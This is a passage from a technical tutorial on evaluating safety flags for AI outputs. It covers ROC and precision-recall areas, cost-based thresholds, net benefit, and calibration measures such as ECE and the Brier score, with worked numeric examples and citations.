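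An operator who cannot accept a false-alarm rate above 5% can use only the leftmost twentieth of the plot. The rest still counts towards the AUROC, so an improvement there can raise the AUROC without helping the operator.

The area remains useful for narrowing down a large set of tests. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) gives the example of researchers with hundreds of candidate blood markers. They cannot sensibly compare that many curves, but they can rank the markers by area and then examine the full curves of the best few.

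### Measuring the low false-alarm region

The simplest alternative is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and report the sensitivity there. McNeil and Hanley (1984) showed how to put confidence limits on this measure. It is easy to explain to an operator: "at a 1% false-alarm rate, the flag catches 70% of hazards". But the estimate can be imprecise, because it uses one point on the curve and depends on the few benign items with the highest scores. With 1,000 benign items, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single item.

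The *partial area* averages over a range of false-alarm rates instead. Between 0% and 10%, a perfect system has a partial area of 0.10 and a random one has 0.005. Because these limits are awkward to interpret, software often rescales the result so that random scores get 0.5 and perfect scores get 1:

standardised partial area = ½ [1 + (partial area − random) / (perfect − random)]

Robin and colleagues applied the partial area to 141 patients who had suffered a brain haemorrhage. They wanted to identify patients likely to have a poor outcome while raising few false alarms, so they looked only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. A standard neurological score had a partial area of 0.031, or about 0.64 after rescaling. A blood marker called S100β had 0.030, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the other end of the curve, where sensitivity exceeds 90%, the neurological score was clearly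 better, with a partial area of 0.043 against 0.014. That advantage didn't matter for their purpose, but it would have counted in a comparison of full areas.

The uncertainty was large. The 95% interval for the neurological score's partial area ran from 0.016 to 0.050, and its sensitivity at 90% specificity could have been anywhere from 33% to 69%. DeLong and colleagues' test does not apply to partial areas, so *pROC* uses the bootstrap instead.

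### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A *precision-recall curve* plots PPV against sensitivity over all thresholds. At a given prevalence, every point on it corresponds to a point on the ROC curve, but the two plots look very different when hazards are rare. The running flag's operating point, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, is near the top left corner of a ROC plot. At 1% prevalence, its PPV is 15.4%, so the same point is near the bottom of a precision-recall plot.

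In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) base their case on the fact that a classifier's ROC point does not depend on the share of positives. In their example, PPV falls from 60% to 33% when that share drops from a half to a quarter, but the ROC point does not move. They argue that viewers of a ROC plot misread high specificity as a sign that most positive verdicts are correct. A precision-recall plot shows directly what share of positive verdicts are correct.

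McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader conclusion, drawn by many researchers, that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for comparing systems whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem describes how the two areas treat false alarms. The AUROC is 1 minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at each hazard's score in turn. For the precision-recall area, each false-alarm rate is divided by the share of all items flagged at that threshold before averaging, and the average is multiplied by the share of benign items before it is subtracted from 1. The division gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where the system flags few items.

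Among the nine outputs, the system makes two mistakes between neighbours in the ranking. It ranks the benign output at 0.7 just above the hazard at 0.6, and the benign output at 0.4 just above the hazard at 0.3. Correcting either mistake raises the AUROC by 0.05, from 0.80 to 0.85. The precision-recall area, calculated as the average PPV at the four hazards' scores, starts at 0.830. Correcting the upper mistake raises it by 0.063 and correcting the lower one by 0.024. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, whatever the prevalence. They conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, and that the rarity of positives does not settle it.

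They recommend the AUROC when nobody knows how people will use a system. They also recommend it when misses are very harmful, because the operator will then set a low threshold, and mistakes at the top of the ranking will not affect which hazards fall below it. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the top candidates matter, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

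They also object that selecting by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with fewer positives. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, they repeatedly chose the change in scores that most improved the precision-recall area. The ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the procedure it became worse in the 1% group. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real data sets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased. A developer who selects a safety flag by precision-recall area could therefore favour a language or a group of users in which hazards are common.

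A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the broad claim, 167 of them without a citation. The paper they cited most often had argued only that the precision-recall curve can be more informative. McDermott and colleagues accept that a ROC plot can give readers too favourable an impression, so they disagree with Saito and Rehmsmeier less than the titles suggest. The precision-recall curve is a good way to show an operator what the flags will look like, but this does not make its area the right number for choosing a system.

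Operators of safety flags often have few reviewers and face serious harm from missed hazards, a case that McDermott and colleagues' recommendations do not settle. The precision-recall area puts more weight on the thresholds such an operator would use, and it is higher for the original nine-item system (0.83) than for its rival (0.68). But it also averages over thresholds the operator would never choose, and its value depends on the proportion of hazards in the test set. Random scores have a precision-recall area of about 0.5 if half of the items are hazards and about 0.01 if 1% are. Sensitivity at a stated false-alarm rate avoids both problems, provided the test set has enough benign items to measure that rate.

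### What an "AUC" means for a yes-or-no flag

The ROC plot of a yes-or-no flag contains its single operating point, plus the two corners that stand for flagging nothing and flagging everything. As Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, points out, software will still report an area, because it joins the three points with straight lines. The area under those lines is

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2

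For the running flag, the area under the ROC curve is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. Comparing random pairs of one hazard and one benign item gives the same number. The flag catches the hazard and leaves the benign item alone with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. It gives both items the same verdict with probability 0.14, and these ties count as half, which adds 0.07 and brings the total to 0.925.

*A Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Imbalanced Data and Future* (2023) and *As easy as APC* (2021), a paper on medical time series, both present this special case as the definition, without limiting the formula to yes-or-no verdicts. For a system with scores, the formula's result depends on the threshold. On the nine outputs, it gives 0.75 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.775 at 0.6 and 0.70 at 0.3, while the actual area is 0.80.

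Comparing a yes-or-no flag's "AUC" with the full area of a system that gives scores is biased against the flag. If the running flag had hidden scores that followed two normal distributions of equal width, its full area would be about 0.98 instead of 0.925. Nobody can check this without the scores, so it is more honest to report the flag's pair of rates. To compare the two systems, an evaluator can set the scored system's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is the same as the flag's, then see which system catches more hazards.

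### A sensitivity floor or a false-alarm budget

An operator can set a minimum sensitivity and choose the highest threshold that still catches that share of hazards. For the nine outputs, a minimum of 75% gives a threshold of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A minimum of 100% lowers the threshold to 0.3 and raises the false-alarm rate to 60%, because one hazard has a low score. This method suits hazards that the operator must not miss, but it does not limit the number of false alarms.

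The floor also needs a margin for sampling error. If a flag catches 90 of 100 test hazards, its true sensitivity could be from about 83% to 94%. For the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, the flag has to catch at least 96 of the 100.

A false-alarm budget is set by how many false alarms reviewers have time to check. If they can check 100 in every 10,000 outputs, of which 9,900 are benign, the false-alarm rate can be at most 1.01%. The threshold is then the score that 1.01% of benign outputs reach or exceed. An operator can set it with few or no labelled hazards, because almost all ordinary traffic is benign. However, the operator will not know what share of hazards the flag misses until someone collects enough hazards to measure sensitivity.

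Both methods set the rate of one kind of error, and the curve then determines the other. This implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator can instead make that judgement first.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a system gives an output a calibrated probability *q* of being a hazard. Leaving the output unflagged has an expected cost of *q* × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of missing a hazard. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C(false), where C(false) is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

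*q* × C(miss) > (1 − *q*) × C(false)

Rearranging gives the cut-off:

*q* > C(false) / [C(false) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. If the scores are not calibrated, the formula gives the wrong threshold.

The ROC curve leads to the same decision without calibrated scores, provided that the operator knows the prevalence *p*. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The extra hits save *p* × C(miss) for each unit of sensitivity, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − *p*) × C(false) for each unit of the false-alarm rate. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the two balance, which happens where the slope of the curve is

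[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [C(false) / C(miss)]

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) give this result in medical terms in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. The two rules agree because the ROC curve's slope at a given score is the likelihood ratio for items with that score, which Bayes' rule converts into a probability.

At 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 19, the slope is 99/19, or about 5.2, so raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if sensitivity rises by at least 5.2 points. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the gain in sensitivity must be at least 526 times the increase in the false alarm rate, which is possible only on the nearly vertical part of the curve at the far left. For rare hazards, sensible thresholds therefore fall within a very small part of the ROC plot.

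Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The formula has no explicit term for the harm of a miss or a false alarm, but using it implies a ratio between them. On a smooth curve, the index is highest where the slope is 1, and at 1% prevalence that threshold is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a miss must be 9,999 times as bad. Rousson and Zumbrunn tested the index on records of 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of heart disease within 30 years. It gave a cut-off of 0.306. For doctors or patients whose own weighing of the two errors led to a much higher or lower cut-off, using 0.306 was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

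*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) rejects the ROC curve as a basis for medical decisions, on the grounds that a doctor needs the probability of illness given what is known about the patient, while the curve shows the probability of a test result given whether the patient is ill. The slope rule partly answers this objection, since the curve does identify the best threshold once the operator adds prevalence and the harm from each type of error. But the rule assumes that these harms are the same for every item, while the paper allows them to differ between patients. A safety flag that covers both spam and suicide risk has the same problem, so its operator needs a separate threshold for each category.

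### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, combined the two kinds of error into a measure called *net benefit*. It counts hits and subtracts false alarms after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = hits / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of items and *t* is the cut-off based on the harms of the two kinds of error. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to an exchange rate. A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a cut-off of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

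The flag in the running example makes 90 hits and 495 false alarms in 10,000 outputs. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarms cancel 495/19, or about 26, of the hits. The net benefit is 64 hits per 10,000 outputs, the same as for a flag that caught 64 hazards and raised no false alarms. Flagging everything would make 100 hits and 9,900 false alarms, for a net benefit of 100 − 9,900/19, or about −421. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, whatever the ratio. The next table repeats the calculation for other ratios.

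| A miss is as bad as | Cut-off *t* | Running flag | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms | 20% | −34 | −2,375 | 0 |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 64 | −421 | 0 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 999 false alarms | 0.1% | 89.5 | 90.1 | 0 |

The flag is worth using if a miss is between 5.5 and about 940 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 5.5, its false alarms outweigh its hits, so flagging nothing is better. Above 940, even the unflagged outputs are risky enough to justify a review. Equivalently, the flag helps when the cut-off *t* is between the hazard rate among unflagged outputs, about 0.1%, and the PPV, 15.4%.

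A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the cut-off, so people who weigh misses and false alarms differently can each read off the result at the cut-off that suits them. The range of cut-offs should fit the problem. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a study of screening for opioid misuse, used cut-offs from 5% to 50%. For a hazard where one miss is as bad as hundreds of false alarms, the whole useful range would lie below 1%.

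Even if nobody knows the right cost ratio, a range is often enough in practice. In the running example, people who put the ratio at 10 and people who put it at 500 would both decide to use the flag. Vickers and colleagues argue that a person who cannot say whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use the test to make a decision anyway.

Net benefit does depend on prevalence, so the evaluator must not take the share of hazards from an assembled test set. Rousson and Zumbrunn give the correction for medical studies that deliberately include many sick people. It uses sensitivity and specificity from the study and prevalence from elsewhere:

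net benefit = sensitivity × *p* − (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

On a test set that is half hazards, the uncorrected calculation would give the flag about 4,487 hits per 10,000 outputs instead of 64. If the true prevalence is unknown, one suggestion is to repeat the calculation over a plausible range of values.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

An evaluator who chooses a threshold on the test data will usually report better error rates than the flag will have in use. With the nine outputs, an evaluator could set the threshold just above 0.7, the highest benign score, and report a false-alarm rate of zero. But a sixth benign output from the same source would have a 1 in 6 chance of outscoring the other five, so the expected false-alarm rate at a threshold chosen this way is about 17%.

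Even worthless scores can seem to work as a flag if an evaluator searches for the best threshold and reports only that one. If the nine scores were in random order, in eight out of nine orderings at least one threshold would have a sensitivity higher than its false-alarm rate.

Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on a separate development set and then counting hits and false alarms on the test set once. If there are too few hazards for two sets, they can use *cross-validation*, in which they develop the system on nine tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth and repeat until every item has been tested. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) reports simulations in which repeating this tenfold procedure several times gave the best correction for overly favourable decision curves.

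A threshold chosen to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the development set may give 1.4% on the test set. The evaluator should report the 1.4% and the sensitivity at the same threshold, with an uncertainty interval for each. Moving the threshold to bring the rate back to 1% would use the test set for development, so the new threshold would need to be tested on fresh items.

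## Whether the score can be read as a probability

Choosing a cut-off based on how harmful each of the two errors is requires *calibrated* scores, meaning that a share *s* of all outputs with the score *s* are hazards. Calibration describes groups of outputs, because a single output is either a hazard or benign. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 ways to measure how far a system's scores are from being calibrated. Most of the common ones start by comparing scores with counts of actual hazards.

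### Building a reliability diagram

Suppose a system has scored 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are hazards, and has used only four different scores. (The prevalence is 10% here so that every row contains enough hazards to count.)

| Score | Outputs | Hazards | Observed frequency | Score minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
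| 0.9 | 50 | 36 | 0.72 | +0.18 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency against the score. If the scores were calibrated, all four points would be on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.01 is slightly above it, so the system understates the risk of those outputs. The other three points are below it because the system overstates the risk. For example, a reviewer who opens the outputs with a stated 90% risk will find hazards in 72% of them.

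Real systems give nearly every output a different score, so the evaluator sorts the scores into ranges, called bins, and plots one point per bin. Lane recommends placing the point at the average score in the bin rather than the middle of the range. If most scores between 0 and 0.1 are close to 0.01, a point at 0.05 would suggest a gap that doesn't exist. The diagram should also show how many outputs each point represents, since the point at 0.9 represents only 50 outputs and the point at 0.01 represents 700.

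### The average gap and the squared error

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of outputs. If bin *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* outputs, an average score *s*ₖ and an observed frequency *f*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*s*ₖ − *f*ₖ|

For the table, this is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.036, so the stated probability is off by 3.6 percentage points on average.

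The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a hazard and 0 for a benign output. A hazard with a score of 0.9 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum, and a benign output with the same score adds 0.9² = 0.81. The four rows of the table add 13.79, 26.00, 14.00 and 11.70, for a total of 65.49. Dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0655.

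Lower is better for both measures, but only the Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by reporting its best estimate of the true probability. A system can lower its ECE by discarding information.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

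With *f* for the overall share of hazards, the parts are:

| Part | Formula | Value for the table |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*s*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² | 0.0042 |
| Resolution | Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*f*ₖ − *f*)² | 0.0287 |
| Uncertainty | *f* × (1 − *f*) | 0.0900 |

The sum is 0.0042 − 0.0287 + 0.0900 = 0.0655, as before. The formula works because the average squared error in a group that shares one score is (*s*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ). Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability, and averaging the second gives uncertainty minus resolution.

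Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the system separates outputs into groups with different hazard rates. Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence, so no system can change it. Replacing the four scores with the observed frequencies would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.0613. Any further improvement would require better separation.

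Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, point out that the decomposition is exact only when the outputs in each group share the same score. They offer a version that is always exact and apply it to forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, over 86 days. A world-leading weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. But its resolution of 0.044 was higher than that of two other methods with better Brier scores. Its Brier score was poor because of its miscalibration term of 0.066, the largest of the four methods compared. Someone who saw only the Brier scores might have discarded a model that mainly needed its probabilities adjusted.

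### A calibrated system that is useless

If 1% of outputs are hazards, a system that gives every output a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated. It has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. Both numbers look excellent, but the system cannot distinguish hazards from other outputs. In Murphy's decomposition, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so the uncertainty term accounts for the whole Brier score.

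Meteorologists call a forecast that always gives the base rate a "climatological forecast" (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*). Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, included such a forecast among the 21 predictors they tested on a collection of data sets. It had the best average rank on a measure related to the ECE. On *log-loss*, a proper score that penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does, only three of the other predictors tended to do worse.

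A *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the system with the constant forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the system) / (Brier score of always stating the prevalence)

Always predicting 1% gives a skill of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. For the table of 1,000 outputs, the skill is 1 − 0.0655/0.09, or 0.27.

At 1% prevalence, the running example shows how much calibration matters. If the flag's verdicts are read as probabilities of 1 and 0, its 505 errors in 10,000 outputs give a Brier score of 0.0505 and a skill of about −4.1, far worse than the useless system. If flagged outputs are instead assigned the flag's PPV of 15.4% and the rest 0.11%, the verdicts are the same, but the Brier score falls to 0.0086 and the skill rises to 0.13. That skill still looks modest, even though the flag is worth using over a wide range of trade-offs between missed hazards and false alarms. When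 hazards are rare, a system gets a high skill score only if it is nearly certain about many of them. The skill score is therefore useful for checking whether a system beats the trivial baseline, but it can't replace net benefit.

### How the bins change the answer

In the table, the system understates the risk of outputs scored 0.01 and overstates the risk of those scored 0.2. If the evaluator puts both groups in one bin, the errors partly cancel. The combined bin has an average score of 0.052 and a hazard frequency of 0.049, and the ECE drops from 0.036 to 0.022 although the system and outputs are unchanged. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the same point about binning in general.

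Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a case where gaps in opposite directions largely cancel within bins. The true probability swings 0.2 above and 0.2 below the stated one 25 times across the range of scores, so the average squared gap is 0.04. With ten bins and unlimited data, the binned version of that measure would be at most 0.016. Few real systems are this erratic, but the example shows that any fixed number of bins can understate the gap.

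The number of bins matters more when the expected calibration error (ECE) is small. In a test on synthetic data in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), changing the number of bins from 5 to 50 moved the ECE by up to 0.02. This was unimportant because the ECE was about 0.43, but a change of that size would determine whether a system with a true error of 0.01 was judged well calibrated.

Bins can be equally wide, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or contain equal numbers of outputs (*equal-mass* bins). Equal width leaves some bins almost empty when most scores are near zero. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found in simulations that equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. They also propose a rule of adding bins as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. They then used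 calibration error to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers, picking the method with the lowest error. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best reference estimate for three classifiers, and the version with their rule did so for seven.

### The gap that chance creates

Adding bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer outputs in each bin, which creates a different error. Suppose a calibrated system gives 100 outputs a score of 0.1. The expected number of hazards is ten, but the actual number will often be seven or thirteen. The ECE uses the absolute gap, so either result counts as 0.03, and these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling. The ECE of a perfectly calibrated system is therefore above zero in nearly every sample.

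Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 examples and 15 bins, and the measured error was consistently large. Chatterjee and Barber's formula indicates its size. For a calibrated system with evenly spread scores, chance produces an average squared gap of about *K*/(6*n*), where *K* is the number of bins and *n* the number of outputs. With 15 bins and 200 outputs, that is 0.0125, or a typical gap of 11 percentage points. With 20,000 outputs, the typical gap is 1.1 points.

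A *debiased* estimator subtracts the amount that chance is expected to add. For squared gaps, that amount is *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1) for each bin. In the table, this lowers the reliability term from 0.0042 to 0.0036, so about a seventh of the apparent miscalibration is expected from sampling noise alone. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the debiased estimator also needs fewer examples. The number needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of linearly, so a hundredfold increase in bins requires about ten times as many examples.

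Other estimators don't use bins. A *smoothed* estimator calculates the hazard frequency at each score from all outputs with nearby scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. The evaluator still has to choose how wide a range of scores counts as nearby. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 for one of its diagrams, which would be far too wide for a safety flag with most of its scores below 0.05.

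Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator has no such setting. It sorts the outputs by score, subtracts each output's score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next output's difference, and averages the products. If the system is calibrated, the differences are positive or negative by chance and the products average to zero. If the system overstates every risk by 0.2, the differences average about −0.2 and the products about 0.04. The estimator can miss errors that fluctuate over ranges narrower than the gaps between neighbouring scores. Without some assumption about how smoothly the error varies, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the ECE, however much data it has.

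Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, compared 17 estimators of calibration error for yes-or-no outcomes. They took the scores of 176 real classifiers, fitted a model of how the true labels depended on those scores, and drew new labels from the model, so they knew the true calibration error, which had a median of 0.012. Most of the estimators that learn the observed frequencies from the same data they are judged on overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the draws.

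Their alternative learns a correction to the scores and uses cross-validation to measure how much it helps on held-out data. A poor correction helps too little, so the estimate tends to be low. It exceeded the true value in only 13% to 34% of draws. For the absolute gap, the plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default version of the new method. An evaluator could reasonably report both, since the plain ECE tends to be too high and the new estimate too low.

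### When nearly all scores are close to zero

None of these estimators solves the most important problem for rare hazards, which is that the ECE can be small even when the high scores are far too high. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 outputs have a score of 0.001, and ten of them are hazards. The other 200 have a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are hazards. Reviewers who open the high-scoring outputs will find a hazard 45% of the time, half the rate that the score implies. Yet the ECE is only 0.009, because it weights each group by its size and those 200 outputs are 2% of the total.

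Equal-mass bins make the diagram worse in this case. With ten bins, the top one would mix the 200 outputs scored 0.9 with 800 scored 0.001. Its point would sit at a mean score of 0.18 and a frequency of 0.09, and the diagram would not show that any output was scored 0.9.

One remedy is to calculate the error only for outputs above a chosen score, which *h-calibration* (2025) describes as a way to remove the influence of many very low scores. Above 0.5, the error in the example is 0.45. Flores and colleagues suggest concentrating on the range of scores where decisions change. If the operator flags outputs at 5%, the scores must correctly separate outputs above 5% from those below it, but confusing a 60% probability with an 80% one does not affect that decision.

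Calibration cannot be assessed separately for each true label, because it compares a score with how often the event occurs among all outputs given that score. *EVEREST* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting solar flares, reports an ECE of 0.0097 for 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 for 104 periods with one. The second figure does not show poor calibration. The observed frequency among periods with a flare is always 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.3 would show a gap of 0.7 in that group.

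### Diagrams without bins, and how far to trust them

Dimitriadis and colleagues used the 86 rain forecasts from Niamey to draw one method's reliability diagram with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three very different pictures. Their alternative determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the hazard frequency should not fall as the score rises, and uses the *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm to find the best fit under that assumption.

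The nine outputs used for the ROC curve show how the algorithm works. In order of score, from 0.1 to 0.9, their outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The hazard at 0.3 comes before two benign outputs, which breaks the rule, so the algorithm pools the three and assigns each a frequency of 1/3. It also pools the hazard at 0.6 with the benign output at 0.7 and assigns each 1/2. The curve is flat at 0 for the two lowest scores, then rises to 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for the two highest. Each flat stretch is a bin, so nobody has to choose the bins by hand. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, curves built this way were closer to the truth than all the binned versions they tried, at every sample size.

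A curve estimated from nine outputs is unreliable, and a diagram should show how uncertain its curve is. A *consistency band* around the diagonal shows how far a calibrated system's points would stray by chance. A *confidence band* around the estimated curve shows where the true frequencies plausibly are.

Consistency bands show which gaps in the table of 1,000 outputs could be due to chance. If the score of 0.2 were correct, 200 outputs would contain 40 hazards on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the observed 30 is within the usual 95% range. If the score of 0.9 were correct, 50 outputs would contain 45 hazards on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the observed 36 is more than four standard deviations too low. The gaps at 0.01 and 0.6 are also too large to be due to chance. These calculations assume independent outputs, but outputs from the same conversation tend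 to be right or wrong together, so the true bands would be wider.

### Slope and intercept

A diagram shows where a system goes wrong, and two numbers can often summarise the pattern. Both use *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, which are zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The evaluator fits the line

log-odds of a hazard = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

For calibrated scores, the *intercept* *a* is 0 and the *slope* *b* is 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, for instance, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an actual probability of 0.75, and a score of 0.1 to 0.25. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means that all the scores are too high. For the data in the table, the slope is about 0.71 and the intercept about −0.69, so the scores are too extreme and tend to overstate the risk.

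The two numbers need less data than a curve because they are estimated from all the outputs together. They also show what kind of correction the scores need, which the ECE cannot. But a straight line can miss a local error, such as scores that are right everywhere except between 0.3 and 0.4, so the two numbers are best reported with a diagram.

### Two different quantities called ECE

The ECE defined above compares the stated probability of a hazard with the frequency of hazards. Many machine-learning papers, including *Socrates Loss* (2026), use the same name for a comparison between the system's confidence in its verdict and the accuracy of that verdict. Confidence here is the probability of whichever verdict the system favours, so a hazard score of 0.2 counts as a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.8. Lane describes this second version as the most common form of calibration for systems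 with several classes.

The expected calibration error (ECE) for confidence can be zero even when the ECE for hazards is not. Suppose that half of the outputs have a score of 0.2 and 30% of those are hazards, while the other half have a score of 0.8 and 90% of those are hazards. The system understates the risk by ten percentage points in both halves, so the ECE for hazards is 0.10. But the system is 80% confident in every verdict, and it is right about 70% of the outputs it calls benign and 90% of those it calls hazards, which averages 80%. The ECE for confidence is therefore zero.

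If the verdict is the more probable of the two labels, a system whose hazard probabilities are right at every score also has the right confidence at every level. An operator who sets a threshold or orders a review queue needs the probability of a hazard, so the expected calibration error (ECE) computed from hazard probabilities is more useful to them than the one computed from confidence. A report that gives only "ECE = 0.02" doesn't show which version was used.

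The two definitions are easy to mix up. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) defines the ECE using the frequency of the positive class, but its formula uses the accuracy of the verdicts and the average score. Taken literally, the formula would penalise good forecasts. If 10% of the outputs with a score of 0.1 are hazards, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But calling all of those outputs benign is right 90% of the time, so the formula would give a gap of 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1).

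### Correcting the scores

If a system's scores are badly calibrated, its developer can correct them without changing the system, using a function learned from labelled examples. Researchers call this *recalibration*. Three common methods differ in how much they can change the scores.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 and a temperature below 1 pushes them away, but a score of 0.5 never moves. In terms of the line above, it can change the slope and not the intercept. *Platt scaling* changes both. *Isotonic regression* uses the pool-adjacent-violators curve itself as the correction, so it can take any shape that never falls. Fitting each of them to the table gives these results:

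| Score | Observed frequency | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 23% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 87% | 70% | 72% |

Temperature scaling does poorly here because most of the scores are too high, and pulling every score towards 0.5 lowers 0.9 but also raises 0.2. Isotonic regression appears perfectly calibrated because it is evaluated on the same data used to fit it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that its calibration error on such data is always zero. Fitted to the nine outputs, it would give any future output scoring above 0.8 a hazard probability of 1, based on only two examples. Any correction, like a threshold, therefore needs to be tested on outputs that weren't used to fit it.

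#### Why the ranking stays the same

Recalibrating with temperature scaling or Platt scaling (with a positive slope) makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but doesn't make the system better at finding hazards. Both methods are strictly increasing, so they preserve the order of the scores and leave the AUROC unchanged, as in the example of the ovarian tumour model. The ROC curve also stays the same, but each point is now at a different threshold. Applying the same correction to the threshold makes the flag mark exactly the same outputs as before.

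Isotonic regression is an exception because it can create ties. On the nine outputs, it gives the same value to the hazard at 0.6 and the benign output at 0.7, so the system gets half credit for a pair it had in the wrong order. The AUROC on those outputs rises from 0.80 to 0.875. This rise is an artefact of fitting and testing on the same data. On new outputs, ties can just as easily discard a correct ordering.

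Manokhin and Grønhaug found small average changes in AUROC with every method they tried, including Platt scaling. This does not contradict the argument, because they had to hold back some training data to fit the corrections. The underlying models therefore learned from fewer examples, which can change the ranking before any correction.

#### Whether recalibration helps in practice

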